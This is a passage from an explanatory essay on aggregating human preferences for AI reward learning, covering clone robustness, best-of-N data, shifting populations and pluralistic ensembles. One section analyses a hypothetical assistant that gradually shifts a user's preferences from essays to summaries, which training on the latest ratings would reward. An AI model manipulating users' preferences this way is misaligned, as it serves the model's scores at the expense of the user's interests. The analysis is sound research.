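Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt a condition from voting theory that says adding duplicates of a candidate should not change the winner. Their version concerns all the scores. Let r be the scores that a method learns from a pool, and r′ the scores it learns after someone adds a new answer y′ that is close to an existing answer y. The method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever y′ is within ε of y,

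$$|r'(y) - r'(y')| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every existing answer } z$$

Near-copies of an answer must get nearly the same score, and adding one must leave the existing scores nearly unchanged. The definition assumes that the datasets with and without the added answer both match the population's true preferences, so sampling error cannot explain any change.

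Standard training fails this test. In the running example with three equally common answers, A scores about 0.31 above B. Adding an exact copy of C raises the lead to about 0.76. A near-copy that people judge almost identically to C has almost the same effect, and the increase doesn't approach zero as the copy gets closer to C.

### Weighting answers by how different they are

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to answers in crowded regions. Their method has four steps:

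1. Represent each answer as a point in space, for example with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers.
2. Choose a region S that stands for all possible answers.
3. Give each answer y a weight w(y) equal to the share of S that is closer to y than to any other answer in the pool.
4. Multiply the loss for each pair by the weights of both its answers, and fit the scores as usual.

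The full loss, with the small penalty that keeps scores finite, is

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

They illustrate the weights with answers at three corners of a unit square. The answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each get a weight of 0.375, and the one at (1, 0) gets 0.25. When they add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the two similar answers have a combined weight of 0.42, not much more than the original 0.375, and the other two weights barely change. As the near-copy moves closer to the original, their combined weight approaches 0.375.

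The fitted scores follow a weighted win rate, which is a Borda score with w in place of the pool's frequencies. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if each person's utility changes smoothly with an answer's position. They also show that the weighted loss approximates training on every possible answer in S. Each answer's weight therefore depends on a measure of distance rather than on the model's writing habits.

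That measure can decide the winner. Suppose S is a line from 0 to 1 and an answer's position depends on its length, with A at 0.1, B at 0.2 and C at 0.9. C is the nearest answer for 45 per cent of the line, so A wins. If positions depend on tone instead, with C at 0.1, A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, C is nearest for only 15 per cent and B wins. Halpern and colleagues say that the weighted loss replaces the task of detecting duplicates with that of specifying when answers count as close. This can be difficult, since two medical answers may differ by one digit in a dose and have nearly the same embedding, even though one is dangerous. Such a pair violates the assumption that utility changes smoothly.

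Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-copies to the dataset, when descriptions about art overtook them. Under the weighted loss, the average rewards for the three topics stayed roughly the same. The researchers built this dataset to demonstrate the problem and say it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

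### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers don't always draw the two answers in a pair independently. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt, and a person, a reward model or another language model picks the best. Developers then pair that answer with either the worst or a random one of the others.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such data if there is one true ranking of the answers. Their formula is simplest when developers draw the rejected answer separately from the pool. Each answer's learned score is then the logarithm of how much more often it appears among the winners than in the pool, plus a constant. If no single answer is common and F(y) is the share of the pool that y beats, this is approximately

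$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

The scores preserve the true order, but the gaps between them grow with N. Suppose one answer beats 90 per cent of the pool and another beats 60 per cent. The gap between their scores is 0.41 when N is 2 and 6.1 when N is 16. Training with β = 1 would multiply the odds of the better answer relative to the other by 1.5 when N is 2 and by about 440 when N is 16. If the scores are bounded and developers pair the best answer with a random or the worst answer from the same batch, the learned gaps approach those of the corresponding independent version as N grows.

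The gap between two answers also grows with the share of the pool ranked between them. In the running example, the two people who prefer A rank C between A and B, but the three who prefer B do not. Adding answers in between can therefore favour one group over another when rankings differ, whereas it changes only the size of the gaps if everyone shares one ranking.

The choice of answers to compare can hide a majority preference when annotators disagree, a case Pukdee and colleagues don't analyse. In the running example, suppose each of the five people sees all three answers and picks the best and the worst. Two people pick A as best and B as worst, while the other three pick B as best and C as worst. Every label that compares A with B therefore favours A, even though three of the five people prefer B, because those three rank A in the middle and never compare it with B. If developers instead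 pair each person's best answer with a random one of the other two, 60 per cent of the labels on A and B favour B, which matches the share of people who prefer B to A.

Adaptive methods use the results so far to choose which pairs to compare next. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) simulated several methods on 100 items, each with one true value. Their best method selects the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. It borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. The method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it.

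Skipping a pair whose result is nearly certain makes sense if items have one true value. In the running example, the only such pair is A and C, because everyone prefers A to C. If annotators label only the other two pairs, B wins 60 per cent of the comparisons in each, and the best fit puts B first with A and C tied.

| Pairs that the five people label | Share of A–B labels that favour A | Order of the fitted scores |
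|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 40% | A, B, C |
| Best against a random other answer | 40% | B, A, C |
| Best against worst | 100% | A, B, C |
| Only pairs with an uncertain result | 40% | B, then A and C tied |

(When an answer never loses or never wins, this order assumes the small penalty that keeps scores finite.)

With best-of-N selection, the Borda theorem no longer applies to the population's preferences. It requires the labels on each pair to reflect everyone's preferences, but each annotator's own ranking determines which pairs that person labels. If a reward model picks the best answer instead, it is more realistic to assume a single ranking. But the new labels then reproduce the collective ranking that the reward model learned from earlier data, including any effect of the earlier pool of answers.

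The developer's labeling budget also matters. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, Pukdee and colleagues reached the same accuracy with 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 as with 8,192 at N = 2, but the smaller set needed twice as many generated answers. They measured accuracy against one existing reward model, which doesn't test whether the selection treats conflicting groups fairly.

### When a newer model writes the answers

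Training changes which answers a model writes, so annotators comparing a newer model's answers see a different pool. This can reverse the collective ranking even with the same annotators and prompts. In the second section, training with β = 1 changed the shares of A, B and C from a third each to 51, 38 and 11 per cent. If the same five people compare answers from the trained model, A's Borda score is 0.52 and B's is 0.56, so B ranks first in the new dataset.

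If developers retrain the original model on the new dataset with the same β, it gives B 50 per cent of the time, A 41 per cent and C 9 per cent. A third dataset drawn from this model would still rank B first. B, the majority's favourite, wins here because training makes C rarer, and comparisons with C were raising A's score. The ranking can also shift in A's favour, for example if a more cautious successor produces more vague non-answers like C.

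Developers who reuse the old dataset avoid this reversal, but they keep a ranking that depends on answers the newer model may rarely write. One argument for drawing the pool from the current model is that an answer's Borda score is then its chance of beating what users would otherwise see. This makes the score a sensible way to look for improvements on the current model, but a weaker basis for a lasting statement of what people collectively prefer, because the answers used for comparison change with every model.

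The newer model may also write answers unlike any in the old dataset. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that the data do not directly constrain a preference model's predictions about such answers. They train language models to search for pairs on which several preference models disagree, so that people can label them. This can correct wrong predictions, but it also adds pairs chosen because they are hard to predict, which changes the pool again.

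Many developers now generate answers, label them and train on them repeatedly. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses what happens in the long run if each model supplies some of the answers for the next round. When majorities form a cycle, the model's behaviour can keep oscillating. When the answers have a sufficiently consistent order, the model can concentrate almost entirely on the top answer, especially if developers also replace the original model with the latest one as the reference for the penalty. Weaker updates, more answers from a fixed source and a fixed reference model all make oscillation less likely. They also slow or limit the concentration, although mixing in answers from a diverse fixed source doesn't remove the tendency to concentrate.

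### When the pool does no harm

If one answer does at least as well as another against every competitor, its average is at least as high whatever weights the pool gives the competitors, so the order of the two answers is the same for every pool. A and B don't meet this condition because A does better against C, but B does better when the two are compared directly.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* gives a condition under which every pair of answers passes. The answers must have an order in which at least half of people prefer each answer to every later one. Also, whenever x comes before y and y before z, people must prefer x to z at least as often as they prefer either x to y or y to z. In the running example, the majority order is B, A, C. People prefer B to C only 60 per cent of the time but A to C 100 per cent of the time, so the condition fails.

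The condition holds whenever the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the population. Standard training then recovers the same scores from any pool that includes all the answers, given unlimited data and a score for each answer that can vary independently. The population as a whole must follow the model, because a mixture of people with different utilities generally doesn't, even if each person does. The order also doesn't depend on the pool under the conditions from the fourth section, where people's deviations from mean utility are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. In both cases, the pool still affects how many labels developers need.

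Under IPO, changing the competing answers can change how strongly training favours the top answer, even when the order stays the same. Suppose three answers have true Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. The gap in Borda score between the best two is 0.15 if nearly all their competitors are copies of the worst answer, and 0.23 if nearly all are copies of the best. For the same β, training with the second set of competitors therefore pushes the model further towards the best answer.

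Developers can test a pair of answers by checking whether the one that wins the direct comparison also does at least as well as the other against every remaining answer. This requires labels from several people on every pair involved, but typical preference datasets have at most one label per pair.

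## When do preferences collected in one context stop being valid in another?

A preference dataset can become outdated even if the comparison pool stays the same. The labels stay fixed after developers collect them, but the people the system affects, the criterion for a good answer, the user's situation, and what people want can all change. A model trained on the old labels would fit them as well as before, so developers couldn't detect the problem from the training results.

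### When different people use the system

In the Pell Grant example, low-income students gain 10 from hearing about the grant and other students lose 1. If q is the share of low-income students, mentioning the grant changes mean utility by

$$10q - (1 - q) = 11q - 1$$

Mentioning the grant therefore gives higher utilitarian welfare once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, so mentioning the grant wins only once q exceeds 1/2.

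Suppose developers collect their labels when q is 20 per cent. The utilitarian rule favours mentioning the grant, and the Borda rule favours leaving it out. If the company then offers the assistant free to public schools and q rises to 60 per cent, both rules favour mentioning the grant, so only the Borda result changes. If the company instead sells mainly to expensive private schools and q falls to 5 per cent, both favour leaving it out, so only the utilitarian result changes. The range of populations for which a dataset remains valid therefore depends on the rule that developers apply to it.

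| Rule | When it favours mentioning the grant |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | q above 9% |
| Borda, very random choices (η = 0.1) | q above 10% |
| Borda, fairly random choices (η = 1) | q above 32% |
| Borda, consistent choices | q above 50% |
| Egalitarian | Same verdict for any mix of the two groups |

The egalitarian verdict ignores q because it depends only on the worse-off group.

A verdict can hold for a wide range of populations and still be a bad one. The Borda verdict doesn't change when the share of low-income students is between 9 and 50 per cent, but in that range it lowers the average student's utility. The range over which the utilitarian verdict holds is also harder to establish, because its threshold is 1/(1 + G), where G is the gain to low-income students, and G can't be determined from the votes.

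The trained system can also change considerably even when the order of the answers stays the same. In the earlier calculation, with β at 5 and q at 20 per cent, training cut mentions of the grant from 50 per cent of the time to 0.1 per cent. With q at 40 per cent, it would cut them only to 12 per cent.

The questions people ask can change too. Wojtowicz and colleagues distinguish the mix of comparisons in training from the mix of choices the system faces in use, and measure welfare on the latter. Their utilitarian optimum picks the option with the higher total utility on each question, so a new mix of questions doesn't change its choices. Under a welfare floor, the choices can depend on the mix. In the example with a second question that benefits high-income students, a floor of 0 didn't reduce total welfare because these students' gains on that question made up for their losses on the grant.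 If the second question falls below a third of all use, their average welfare drops below zero and the system has to mention the grant less often.

### Whose preferences do existing datasets contain?

Many datasets don't record enough about annotators for these calculations. HH-RLHF contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, but doesn't show which annotator gave each label.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record who was giving the preferences. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Each person filled in a survey, then held conversations with language models, some about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models replied to the opening message, and the person rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible"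 to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them and on the topic of conversation. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than it did overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in conversations without a set theme, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the regional differences may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

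They also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew a panel, picked the model its members rated highest on average, and checked how others rated that model. Panels of US men chose models that served the US population less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to do slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but non-white people were worse off, which a test based on the overall average would have missed.

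Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others drawn at random. A developer who deploys a single model would therefore give most people a model that isn't their first choice, although they might still like it.

The Community Alignment dataset, which Wojtowicz and colleagues used for their welfare calculations, was meant to fill some of PRISM's gaps. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows how people disagree about the same answers.

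In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people from the same countries everyday requests with four answers each. Some answers leaned towards traditional or secular values, others towards security or self-expression. In every country, people's choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. But the English answers from the language models they tested leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, which matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

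A dataset can't record a preference for an answer that nobody saw. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets contained one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. They had an AI judge label answers to PRISM's prompts according to a chosen set of values, and fine-tuned models on these labels. With PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models beat the untuned ones about half the time, as they would by chance. With the varied answers, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The same AI judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether models can learn such preferences from the data, but not whether real users would notice a difference.

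Differences in values within each country also limit what a developer can infer from nationality. A sample with the correct mix of countries could still misrepresent the values of the target population.

### When the criterion changes

Half of the labels in the HH-RLHF dataset record helpfulness, and half record harmlessness. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of mixing these criteria by training one reward model on each half and a third on both together. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one, and they counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

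They also tried a method of their own, distributional preference learning. It gives each answer a range of scores rather than one. In the simpler of its two versions, the scores for answer y follow a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y), and the predicted chance that y beats z is

$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(z)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people disagree about an answer because they apply different criteria, its standard deviation should be large. The other version learns a probability for each of several fixed scores, so the distribution can have any shape.

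| Labels and method | Harmful answer scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

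The first two rows show that a model trained on one criterion was a poor judge of the other. The model trained on helpfulness did no better than chance at avoiding the harmful answer, and the one trained on harmlessness did no better at recognising the more helpful answer. Pooling the labels produced a compromise between the two criteria that nobody had chosen.

Learning a distribution of scores for each answer didn't reduce the problem by itself. When answers were ranked by their average scores, harmful ones came out on top more often than under standard training. The improvement came from ranking answers cautiously, by the first percentile of their scores. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their first percentiles are about −2.7 and −0.7, so the refusal ranks higher.

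Caution protects against the criterion by which an answer looks worst, which makes sense for jailbreaks, but a cautious model would leave out the Pell Grant. Even if the model learned everyone's utilities perfectly, the first-percentile utility would be −1 for mentioning the grant, because 80 per cent of students lose 1, and 0 for leaving it out.

The method was more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers, rather than from disagreement about the same answer:

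$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for both together. In the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A drop in r² within one version suggests that the labels mix contexts, but it can't show which ones, and careless labelling could have the same effect. No fixed cut-off would separate pooled from unpooled data, since 0.53 appears in both groups.

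Later work has tried to infer which criterion applies. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, learn several reward functions from ordinary comparisons, along with weights that depend on the prompt:

$$P(y \succ z \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x, y) - r_k(x, z)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt and w_k(x) is the weight on reward function k. A prompt about medication could put most of the weight on a function that rewards safety, and a request for a joke could favour another. A few labels with added context, such as a user's instructions, then adjust the weights. If two functions start with equal weights and give a new label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the simplest version of the update changes their weights to 0.75 and 0.25.

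Shen and colleagues prove that when labels come from different groups, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error, relative to a model that is given each label's group, that no amount of data removes. In the Pell Grant example, a single model can match the overall vote exactly, but it can't predict which student will want the information. A mixture of reward functions improves on the single model by using context, so it helps little if the prompt doesn't reveal who is asking or what they need.

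### When the user's situation changes

A person may still hold a preference but not want it applied to the current decision. Someone who loves spicy food may prefer a mild recipe when cooking for a small child. A label or stored note such as "likes spicy food" doesn't record when the preference applies.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants that remember users' preferences can tell when to set them aside. Its benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations. The stored preference and the request are the same within each pair, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. In one pair, a user whose stored preference is for only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in one situation, but only enough for coffee from the self-service urn in the other.

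Eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, first chose from four prepared replies. Depending on the model, they chose correctly in both situations for 24 to 66 per cent of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, both were appropriate in only 4 to 18 per cent of the pairs that Lu and colleagues scored. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 per cent of pairs. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply for the user who could only afford the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later.

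These figures may exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.5 wrote the situations and the candidate replies, and another language model judged the open-ended answers. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered both options without committing to one, although such an answer is sometimes reasonable. Two people checked a sample of 200 pairs and nearly always agreed with each other about when the preference applied. The best model still failed on a third of pairs in the multiple-choice test, which doesn't depend on an AI judge.

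The models were given the relevant facts and still often misused the preference. A reward model trained on pooled labels usually has less information, because it receives the prompt but not the circumstances in which the annotator judged the answers. If annotators imagined cooking for themselves, their labels are poor evidence of what a parent needs.

### When people change their minds

Repeating a question can reveal whether someone's answer is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test models.

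Ten people is a small sample, and dropping weak preferences is itself a choice about how to aggregate them. If high-income students called the answer without the Pell Grant slightly better and low-income students called the answer with it much better, dropping the weak labels would leave only the low-income students' labels, and the answer with the grant would win unanimously. A utilitarian would choose the same answer here, but dropping the labels would give that result even if the low-income students gained less in total than the high-income students lost.

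Ghafouri and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave different scores to identical content. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real opinion and in 14 had made up a preference on the spot. They attributed four to the measurement method and only one to a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. All PRISM's data came from a single month, so these cases provide little evidence about how people's values change over years. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) treats reversals of moral choices as a problem for computational methods for learning people's morals by asking them.

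Random reversals do less damage to a collective ranking than a change of mind. Suppose each person gives the opposite of their settled preference with probability e. If a share p of people really prefers y to z, the expected share of labels for y is

$$\tfrac12 + (1 - 2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

With e at 0.1, a true majority of 60 per cent appears as 58 per cent. Every Borda score moves towards ½ by the same proportion, so the order doesn't change. More labels can therefore correct for this kind of instability, provided that everyone is equally unreliable about every pair. But if 15 per cent of people switch permanently from preferring y to preferring z, the majority now prefers z, and more labels from before the switch would only make the old majority look more certain.

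*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that models trained on a static snapshot may fail to predict later decisions if people's way of deciding shifts. Researchers can distinguish the two by asking the same people again after different intervals. If 10 per cent of answers are random reversals, two sessions will agree about 82 per cent of the time whether they are a week or a year apart. Agreement that keeps falling as the interval grows suggests real change. (People may also remember their earlier answers for the first few days, which would make the short-term agreement look too good.)

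A rating can stop being valid even if the person's values haven't changed, because they gave it too early. A student can rate advice about college applications minutes after reading it but may not find out for a year whether it was good, and asking for another rating straight away wouldn't help. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that one-off judgements can mislead when the consequences of an answer come later or when a user learns something relevant only by following the advice.

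### Preferences that the system has shaped

An AI system can also change what people want, and then it's unclear which preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem formally. The usual model of a system that acts over time has one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function R_θ depends on the person's current preferences θ, which the system's actions can change. The same event can therefore be good by a person's old preferences and bad by their new ones.

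Suppose a user values a demanding essay at 10 and a quick summary at 4. An assistant that keeps praising summaries could gradually change the user's preferences until the essay is valued at 3 and the summary at 12. Judged by the user's original preferences, the assistant has replaced something worth 10 with something worth 4. Judged by the user's preferences at each moment, it has raised the value of its answers from 10 to 12. Training on the user's latest ratings would reward this change even if the assistant could easily have written the essay. The paper shows that existing alignment methods can systematically reward such questionable influence.

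Always judging by the original preferences would remove that incentive, but it would also count some welcome changes as losses. A user who used to prefer summaries but learned to enjoy demanding essays would seem worse off. Whether a change is manipulation or learning depends on how it came about, which neither set of ratings records.

### Standards tied to a system's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that each AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role. The people with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. Developers would then align many systems with different standards instead of aligning one system with humanity's pooled preferences.

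This would give a simple answer in the Pell Grant example. A human college counsellor who never mentioned financial aid because most students at the school were rich would be doing the job badly. A standard that requires counsellors to mention aid to anyone who might qualify applies whether that is 5, 20 or 60 per cent of students, and nobody has to estimate utilities. Standards could also specify when safety comes before helpfulness and forbid an assistant from trying to change what its users want.

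People seem more likely to agree on such standards in some areas than others. PRISM's participants mostly agreed that it was important for answers to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. Kirk and colleagues also found only a weak connection between what people called important in the survey and how they later rated the models, although they suggest that the conversations or the task may partly explain this. Even a standard people agree on might therefore not produce the answers they prefer when they see them.

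One objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that negotiation only moves the aggregation problem. If the parties can't agree, they need a rule for deciding, and if agreement has to be unanimous, anyone satisfied with the current situation can block a change. This is a serious problem for the idea that standards replace social choice. But people may find it easier to agree on what a counsellor owes every student than on how to answer each question, and they can see and challenge a written standard more easily than a reward model's weights.

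Another difficulty is that a general-purpose assistant may act as an editor, a tutor and a source of medical information within one conversation, and users don't always make clear which they want. Even with a precisely defined role, developers would still need preference data for the details. A counsellor's duty to mention the grant, for example, doesn't settle how long the explanation should be. The standards would also need revising as roles change. The proposal is most convincing for specialised systems whose human counterparts already have recognised duties.

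### Testing and repairing an old dataset

The easiest precaution is to record the context when collecting the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues could train on helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the dataset marked which half each comparison belonged to. If the dataset also records annotator identifiers, dates and instructions, a developer can check whether the collective ranking differs between groups, criteria or periods. Developers can't use these records to recover a context that nobody recorded, and detailed profiles create privacy risks, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge for PRISM even though it uses pseudonymous identifiers.

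Reweighting can correct for a change in the mix of known groups. To adapt labels from a population with 20 per cent low-income students to one with 60 per cent, a developer would multiply the weight of each low-income student's label by 3 and each high-income student's by 0.5. This reduces precision, so 1,000 weighted labels are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. A developer can also try different values of q to see how far the population would have to shift before the verdict changes.

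Reweighting assumes that the low-income students in the sample resemble those who will use the system. If the sampled students were all native English speakers and the new users aren't, extra weight doesn't supply the missing preferences. Reweighting also can't represent a group that is absent from the data, and it doesn't help if everyone in the group has since changed their mind.

Conditioning on context goes further by letting the predicted preference depend on the user's history or situation. Training separate models for different groups is one version of this. But a model may use context without correctly inferring the user's preferences from it. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models examples of which answers a user had chosen and rejected, then swapped the labels so that the examples described someone with the opposite tastes. About 86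 per cent of the predictions that had been correct did not change after the swap.

Adding the examples sharply raised accuracy on the training data, so the models were using them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics a user had asked about. Their remedy turns each past comparison into a small adjustment to some of the model's weights, and swapping the labels reverses the direction of that adjustment. It improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods. Swapping the labels is also a useful test for any personalised system, just as PairPref's paired situations test whether an assistant responds to circumstances. But no method can take into account a fact that the user hasn't revealed, and predicting each person's preference doesn't settle whose should prevail when a single answer affects several people.

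When preferences may have changed over time, developers need new labels. If support for an answer has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent for one pair, they would need about 190 new labels to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, even if the old figure was exact. Collecting that many labels for each of thousands of pairs is expensive, so they would have to pool similar prompts or choose which pairs to recheck. Formenti and colleagues look for comparisons on which several preference models give different answers, but they acknowledge that models can give the same answer and still be wrong. Models trained on the same old labels could easily all predict a preference that people no longer hold, so developers should also recheck a random sample of comparisons.

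Collecting new labels doesn't remove a system's influence on its users' preferences. If an assistant has taught its users to prefer summaries, a new survey of those users will record that preference. Developers could compare these users with people who have never used the assistant, although the two groups may have differed from the start. Even a clear difference wouldn't show whether the users had learned something or had gradually given in to the assistant.

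## Should disagreement be merged at all, and who should choose the rule?

An election has to merge voters' preferences because only one candidate can hold the office. But a chatbot has millions of separate conversations and can answer differently in each. If two of the five people in the running example want answer A and the other three want B, a developer could in principle give each person the answer they want.

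The Pell Grant example shows how merging preferences can lower mean utility. Always mentioning the grant raises mean utility by 1.2, the most that any policy can achieve if it treats all students alike. An assistant that mentioned the grant only to low-income students would raise mean utility by 0.2 × 10 = 2, because the other students would no longer lose 1 each.

The argument doesn't extend to mistakes, such as a preference for a medical answer with the wrong dose in it.

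### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. For any two answers, we can add up the weights of the models that score y above z:

$$\hat P(y \succ z) = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big]$$

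The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if this total matches the share of annotators who prefer y to z. It is calibrated to within ε if the squared difference between the total and the share, averaged over prompts and pairs, is at most ε.

In the running example, everyone prefers A to C, so every model in a perfectly calibrated ensemble must rank A above C. The possible rankings are therefore ABC, ACB and BAC. Only BAC puts B above A, so it needs a weight of 0.6 to match the 60 per cent who prefer B to A. BAC also puts B above C, which matches the 60 per cent who prefer B to C, so ABC gets no weight and ACB gets the remaining 0.4. The ensemble recovers the two groups and their sizes without any record of who gave which label.

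Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal which groups a population contains. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. An ensemble built for one population is perfectly calibrated for the other, although nobody in the first ranks B first and half of the second does. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to match the observed splits, not to reconstruct the true groups.

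A good ensemble can be small. If we drew k annotators at random and built a reward model that matched each one's preferences, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would be no more than 10 percentage points, however large the population. But developers don't have the annotators' true reward functions, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single prompt when every pairwise share is known.

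Their practical method builds the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns from the observed shares rather than from majority labels, and each later model concentrates on the pairs the ensemble still predicts badly. They readjust all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model, if that model is treated as predicting 0 or 100 per cent for every pair. That standard is easy to beat when annotators are divided. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 60–40 split, so the comparison doesn't show that an ensemble predicts disagreement better than standard training does. The method also needs several labels on each pair, which most preference datasets lack.

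Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the system once each reward model has its own trained language model. The first is to show the user several answers, either separately or combined into one statement. The second is to pick the language model that best fits the user's stated preference, and the third is to draw one at random according to the weights.

### Answers in proportion to support

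In the running example, drawing at random would give A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for this proportionality without fitting an ensemble. They group people by the answer they rank first, and try to give each answer a probability close to its group's share of the population.

Pairwise comparisons limit how large each group can be. Anyone who ranks A first prefers it to every competitor, so A's group can't be larger than A's share of the vote in its worst contest. The method calculates this limit for every answer and rescales the limits so that they add up to 1:

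$$u(y) = \min_{z \ne y} P(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z} u(z)}$$

A's worst result is 0.4, against B. B's is 0.6, against both A and C, and C's is 0, against A. These results are upper limits on the size of each group. They add up to 1, so each group must be exactly as large as its limit, and the policy gives A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent.

When the limits add up to more than 1, each answer still gets at least its group's share divided by the sum of the limits. In the population where half rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every limit is ½, so the policy gives each answer a third of the time. B gets a third although nobody ranks it first, and A and C each get two-thirds of their group's share.

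No other method could guarantee more from the same data. If M answers tie in every pair, some answer must get a probability of 1/M or less. Half of the population could rank that answer first while the other half ranks the answers in exactly the reverse order, so no method can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

Proportionality also conflicts with the Condorcet criterion, which would give everyone B. Kim and colleagues propose a compromise that makes each answer's probability proportional to u(y)e^{κu(y)}. This is the proportional policy at κ = 0, and at κ = 5 it picks B 80 per cent of the time. As κ grows, it approaches a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

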